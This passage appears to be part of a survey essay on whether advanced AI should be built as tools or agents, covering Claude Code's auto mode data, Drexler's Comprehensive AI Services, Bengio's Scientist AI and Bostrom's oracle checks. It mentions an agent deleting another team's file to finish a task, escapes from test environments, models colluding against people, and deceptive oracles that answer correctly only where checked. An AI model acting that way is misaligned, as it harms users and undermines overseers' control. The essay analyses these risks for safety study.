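The automatic-approval figures compare people with fewer than 50 sessions with people who had reached 750. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a sign that people stop approving each step and instead watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the company also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that some may be changing a default they never liked. People who disliked the product probably left before their 750th session, which would also make experienced users look more trusting.

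Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption also can't prevent a harmful command that has already run.

People supervise agents less on complex tasks. Among actions that customers' own agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, some human involvement appeared in 87% of those on the simplest tasks, 67% of those on complex ones, and 73% overall. These figures are upper limits, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can test a result before they rely on it, so these habits may not carry over to medicine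 or law.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans, so they run without approval prompts (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code resumes the approval prompts.

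The company's main reason was that users approved 97% of the prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this alone does not prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which researchers replaced the text of one prompt partway through a coding session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These reviewers were already giving little protection, whereas Amdahl's law explains why a firm might remove a careful reviewer to save time.

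Anthropic gains from this conclusion because it sells the product, and it reports that customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. Anthropic examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

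One figure in the same announcement supports Karnofsky's view. When Claude Code presented a whole plan, users rejected it 39% of the time. They may have rejected many plans for reasons of taste, so this does not show that they would catch a dangerous one. But it suggests that people exercise judgement when they have a meaningful choice. Karnofsky wanted a tool to show users a readable plan, so a stream of small permission requests is a poor test of his idea.

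### Control without approving every step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept much of Gwern's premise but reject the alarming conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they write that when a person must approve every action, either the approval usually becomes a formality or the system loses out to a less safe competitor. But they regard such approval as only one extreme form of control. Operators can also audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs, limit its access to what its task requires, and make its actions reversible. Circuit breakers can stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

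Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to favour such controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and they want regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a strong reputation for safety, pulled ahead. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Companies in mining, meatpacking and steamboats also commonly raced to cut corners on safety, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the harm they cause.

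The example shows that competition can reward safety. It also supports Gwern, because the company that won on safety uses cars with no human driver, so the market rewarded a careful agent rather than a tool. Crashes are also visible, and people can usually tell whose car was involved, so a careless company suffers for them fairly quickly. There is no such warning before a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a very large company might do enormous damage before its poor safety record put it out of business, and they propose preventing such concentrations of power. They leave military AI out of their analysis, although it is one of Gwern's main examples of competition eroding human control.

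Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the change to be slow. Hospitals, courts and insurers often still use decades-old statistical methods because complex models are hard to test. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests, then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most work does not need superhuman speed. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they think engineers can automate only the part that must be fast and leave people in charge of the whole system. Programmers have handed over control much faster than this suggests, perhaps because mistakes in programming are unusually easy to find and undo.

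Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Bostrom about more than speed. They do not expect AI to become meaningfully more capable than people assisted by AI, and they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. If they are right, ordinary engineering controls may be enough. Otherwise, people would increasingly depend on other AI systems to do the monitoring, as users of auto mode already do. Bostrom's objection to automatic plan-checkers would then apply, since the checker itself has to be trustworthy.

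### Karnofsky's forecast

Forum members tried to score Karnofsky's forecast that AGI would be a tool by default in *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, when chatbots were the most capable general systems in wide use. JP Addison, one of the members, thought both sides had been fairly wrong. He found AI more general than supporters of tools had expected, but also "extremely non-agentic", which surprised him because he had expected such general ability to require agency.

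In April 2023, another commenter thought that AI was clearly heading towards agents unless people coordinated to prevent it. He said he would be very wrong if, five years later and without such coordination, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without people involved. Systems began doing this before the five years were up. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the median stayed at about 45 seconds. Anthropic also reports that the share of projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site, with coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025.

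Karnofsky was right about the first stage. Chatbots were general systems that answered questions and left the action to people, and they became useful before agents did. This also counts against his later worry that effective tools might be much harder to build than effective agents. But he was wrong to expect that development would settle there by default. Developers turned the same kind of model into agents by connecting it to software and running it repeatedly. Anthropic quotes the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as a system that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", which is close to the short "master" loop that Tallinn had described to Karnofsky in 2011.

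The failed forecast does not refute Karnofsky's claim that tools are safer. People may choose agents because they are faster or less tiresome to supervise, even if agents are more dangerous. Karnofsky had expected people to review a step less carefully only once it had proved reliable, but many Claude Code users were approving commands without much scrutiny before anyone had shown that this was safe.

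## Designs meant to give the benefits without an agent

If users tire of checking what a tool proposes, something other than their review has to make it safe. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed changing how developers divide up the work. He wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked, and called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

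### Many services instead of one agent

In a summary with the same title as Drexler's report, Rohin Shah (2019) defined a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, but each job ends when the text is finished. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, they penalise any computing it uses for something else.

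Bostrom had doubted that programmers could cover a modern economy with separate weak programs, because there are too many tasks and they keep changing. Drexler answered that the programming could be automated too, since building a service is itself a task. When a new job comes up, development services can design, train and test a system for it. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent could, though no single service could do it all.

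Drexler treated self-improvement in the same way. One service might find a better training method, and another might use it to build the next generation of development tools. Progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. He thought people could steer this process from outside by setting its objectives and monitoring its resources and products, because basic research on algorithms need not affect the outside world directly. The escapes from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic make that harder to assume.

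### One project, stage by stage

Suppose a city wants a flood barrier. Drexler described how services might share out an engineering design, and in later work how they might share out a large undertaking. Together, his accounts suggest roughly this division:

| Stage | What services do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Discuss the project and raise likely concerns | Say what they want and what they would not accept |
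| Requirements | Turn the discussion into a technical specification | Correct the specification |
| Design | Generate, simulate and score many candidate barriers | Wait for the results |
| Choice | Criticise the best designs and report their costs, benefits and risks | Compare the options and pick one |
| Construction | Carry out separate jobs with fixed budgets and monitor the results | Authorise the work and revise the plan |

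Services do most of the planning in the design stage, which is the kind of search that worried Bostrom. If the specification mentions only the city, the best-scoring barrier may flood the villages downstream. Drexler wanted models that predict human disapproval, trained on material such as news, law and fiction, to flag the harm to the villages even if nobody had mentioned them. Other services would compete to find faults in the design. He acknowledged that avoiding perverse results still depends on how good the options are and how well they are assessed. CAIS therefore doesn't remove Bostrom's problem, but it gives people several chances to catch a bad design, provided the services that check the design don't miss the same faults as the ones that produced it.

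Drexler also wanted the advice itself to be free of manipulation. An adviser that tries to produce results in the world would score a plan by

`(chance that people accept the plan) × (value if they follow it)`

whereas his adviser would use only the second factor. If people would accept a plan worth 10 points 30% of the time and a plan worth 6 points 90% of the time, the first rule gives them 3 and 5.4. It prefers the weaker plan, and it also rewards any wording that makes people more likely to agree. Drexler's rule prefers the plan worth 10 and gives no credit for persuasion. Grace had made much the same point about tools. But Drexler warned that companies compete for users, so the market may select advisers that tell people what they like to hear, whatever rule the developers wrote down.

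### What Drexler accepts from Bostrom

Drexler shared Bostrom's concern about agents and found it persuasive that nobody can safely give a self-improving, general-purpose agent a broad goal, or even some goals that look narrow. He also relied on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system with any level of intelligence can have more or less any goal. If so, even a superintelligent system can have a small goal with a deadline.

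He denied that great ability has to take the form of such an agent, or that people have much practical reason to build one. He also denied that stronger optimisation naturally affects more of the world, because when a task has a budget, using more resources than necessary makes the result worse. On this view, the search Bostrom described, which acquires extra computers, is dangerous only if its criterion leaves out their cost.

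This is a good reply to the scenario of runaway power-seeking, but it does not cover every way an agent can overstep its task. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's tests had a small, bounded job, and deleting the file helped it finish.

Drexler also did not claim that CAIS would be safe. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that services could help bad actors, and that someone would probably build AGI agents unless others prevented it. He hoped that people would already have used superintelligent services to prepare defences by then. Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asked why there would be time to prepare, since someone could use the same services to build an agent as soon as those services appeared.

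### Whether one general system would win

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). He agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

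Ngo doubted that complex work divides neatly. While writing his post, he kept revising an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how separate services would share that impression. He accepted that a system could have modules, just as a brain has lobes. But nobody assigned each lobe a task that people understand, whereas CAIS needs every part to have a known job. Ngo expected systems that learn their own internal divisions to do better. People also use the same mental faculties for most tasks, so merging services that need similar faculties would be more efficient than training each one separately.

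Shah had a similar view, based on the record of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had beaten systems assembled from designed parts. He expected services to come first, because structured methods need less computing power, and integrated systems to replace them gradually. Drexler replied by email that agents look simpler and more flexible only because people imagine them as a closed box, and that something inside the box still has to plan, test and coordinate.

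That is true, but it does not show which arrangement works better. Language models have since provided much of the evidence Shah and Ngo needed. One model can now translate, write programs and plan a project, without a separate system for each task.

Even if services remained separate, they might together become an agent. Ngo thought that combining them for unfamiliar tasks would require a coordinator that understood the world broadly and worked over long periods. If that coordinator had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He also expected companies to drop their human managers, because once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategy, the company may as well let the AI decide, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

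Drexler's report gives leaders a reason to keep strategic decisions for themselves. Competition may force them to hand over fast decisions, as in missile defence or trading, but strategy is slower and the stakes are higher. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and even a hurried leader can pick from a list. This answers Gwern's argument about speed better than it answers Ngo's argument, because a leader who always picks the top option exercises little control.

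Dai described a shorter route to an agent, in which someone could connect a service that makes plans to one that executes them, and connect both to the internet. If asked to cure cancer, the planner might return a plan that kills everyone, and nobody would read it before it was executed. Shah answered that Drexler would not call this an AGI agent, because nobody had trained the combined system to pursue one long-term goal, and people could still inspect the plan as it passed between the services. He admitted that this did not clearly solve any major problem. Today's coding agents are close to what Dai described, especially when they run in auto mode.

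### Drexler's reassessments

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT made language models famous. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but conceded that a single general technology could provide many of them. This, he wrote, "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument that a unified agent would be more complex to build. He now thought that general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected, and that their development seemed likely. He also found it worrying that a model trained to imitate people could act out the worst behaviour expected of agents, even if it had no reason to.

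He kept most of his earlier model. Language models learn during training and can then work without learning more, as he had said services could. A broad language model can also fill a narrow role, so general ability need not imply a general goal. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable or safer than a set of task-focused systems, and he expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI.

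Drexler is more confident in his later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He describes current AI as "a pool of resources, not a creature", because developers combine many models and run them in thousands of roles. He now compares the safe arrangement to an institution such as a space programme, where nobody understands everything and no single mind is in charge. Competing models would propose plans, people would choose among them with the help of AI critics, and specialised systems would carry out limited jobs.

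The models might cooperate against the people. To prevent this, Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles and different training, and restricting their communication, so that no component has to be trustworthy by itself. In a forum discussion, he added that defectors make large conspiracies difficult even among humans. These measures help against deliberate plotting, but they help less when the critics have learned the same mistake from similar data, since they can then all approve a bad plan without coordinating.

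Jack Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, found much of this sensible. Clark, who works at Anthropic, thought that building institutions for AI in advance was among the best defences against people losing their influence. He also described sending agents to read thousands of research papers while he hiked, and said his next step would probably be "lieutenant agents" to hand out work while he slept. He wanted them so that no time would be wasted, but they would take over part of the job that Drexler reserves for people.

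### Scientist AI

Drexler's services may include agents, as long as their tasks are bounded. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues wanted a core system with no agency at all. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), they proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part, the world model, generates theories that could account for the available data. The other part answers questions by drawing on those theories. Both keep track of how uncertain they are:

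`P(answer | data) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)`

For example, suppose two theories about a new drug are consistent with the data. One has a probability of 70% and implies a 1% chance of serious harm, while the other has a probability of 30% and implies a 60% chance. The formula gives 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6, or about 19%. A system that used only the more likely theory would report 1%.

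Bengio and his colleagues suggested using such a system to check agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate were above a set limit. With a limit of 5%, the rule would block the release of the drug in the example. The design is attractive because training would reward the predictor for accurate probabilities rather than for pleasing anyone or finishing a task.

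However, a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If it announces that the bank is sound, the bank may survive. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the system should give. If developers score a predictor on what happens after its forecasts are published, it could come to favour forecasts that make themselves true, and so steer events.

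Developers can reduce this problem by training the system only on outcomes that its own forecasts could not have influenced, and by asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer, but users then get a forecast for a world slightly different from their own. Using the system as a check on agents is also difficult because, when the rule blocks an action, nobody finds out whether the system correctly predicted what that action would do.

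The predictor can also become part of an agent if something like Tallinn's "master" loop repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. The Scientist AI would still have no goal, but the combined system would. The safety of that combined system would depend on who can query the Scientist AI and whether every action has to pass the harm check.

If an agent tries many actions until the system approves one, the system may approve an unsafe action by mistake, and this becomes more likely the more actions the agent tries. Explicit uncertainty should help, because the system should give cautious estimates for unfamiliar actions, but only if it recognises that they are unfamiliar. The 2025 paper set out a research plan rather than a working system. That June, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to pursue the research.

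### Answers that need no trust

Bostrom suggested that people who did not trust an oracle at all could still ask it questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, finding a mathematical proof may take more insight than any human has, but a simple mechanical procedure can check the proof and reject it if it is invalid, so the oracle does not need to be honest.

Bostrom suggested testing a random sample when checking every answer is impractical. Suppose an oracle gives 10,000 answers and people check 100 of them. If 3% of the answers were wrong, the chance that all 100 would pass is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%, so a clean sample is good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. Dozens of answers could still be wrong, and one might be disastrous. The method also fails for questions that people could never check, because a deceptive oracle might answer correctly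 only the questions it expects people to check.

For those cases, Bostrom also suggested putting the same question to several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people the answer only if all of them agreed. Oracles that cannot communicate would find it hard to settle on the same lie, because there are many possible lies and only one true answer. He wanted people to limit how many questions they asked and how much detail they read, in case an oracle used its answers to manipulate them.

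OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, produced an answer of this kind. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of the company's AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, under a smooth outside force. OpenAI published the proof on September 8, 2026. A computer checked it, so people can accept the theorem without trusting the agents.

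The run also does not fit clearly into Drexler's categories. Like a service, it took one question and ended with an answer, but agents did the work. The check covered only what they produced, so it would not have revealed whether an agent had broken into another company's computers along the way. It therefore does not address Bostrom's worry about what a search does before it displays a result.

People also have to make sure the computer checked the statement they care about. OpenAI's theorem allows an outside force, so it does not show whether the equations can blow up without one. Mathematicians can see the difference because both statements are short and exact.

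Most practical plans have no formal statement of what counts as success. A plan for a flood barrier succeeds if it protects people at a reasonable cost without doing unacceptable harm elsewhere, and no list of formal rules captures that. Its success also depends on future storms, the builders and how residents respond, so a computer can't verify the plan line by line in advance. A simulation helps, but the search may find a plan that works only because of errors in the simulation, and a full test means building the barrier.

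Software is an intermediate case. In his later essay, Drexler expects AI to write programs together with proofs that they work, which would catch code that passes its tests but is still wrong. Such a proof shows that the program meets its specification, but people still have to decide whether the specification describes what they need.

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue that takes the idea of a question-answering AI to its limit. One character proposes an AI that only answers questions, and another objects that its safety depends on how well its makers can give it that goal and no other. The dialogue ends with an oracle that answers whether a statement can be proved from the standard axioms of set theory. Such an oracle could help settle a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, but it could not tell a city which flood barrier to build.
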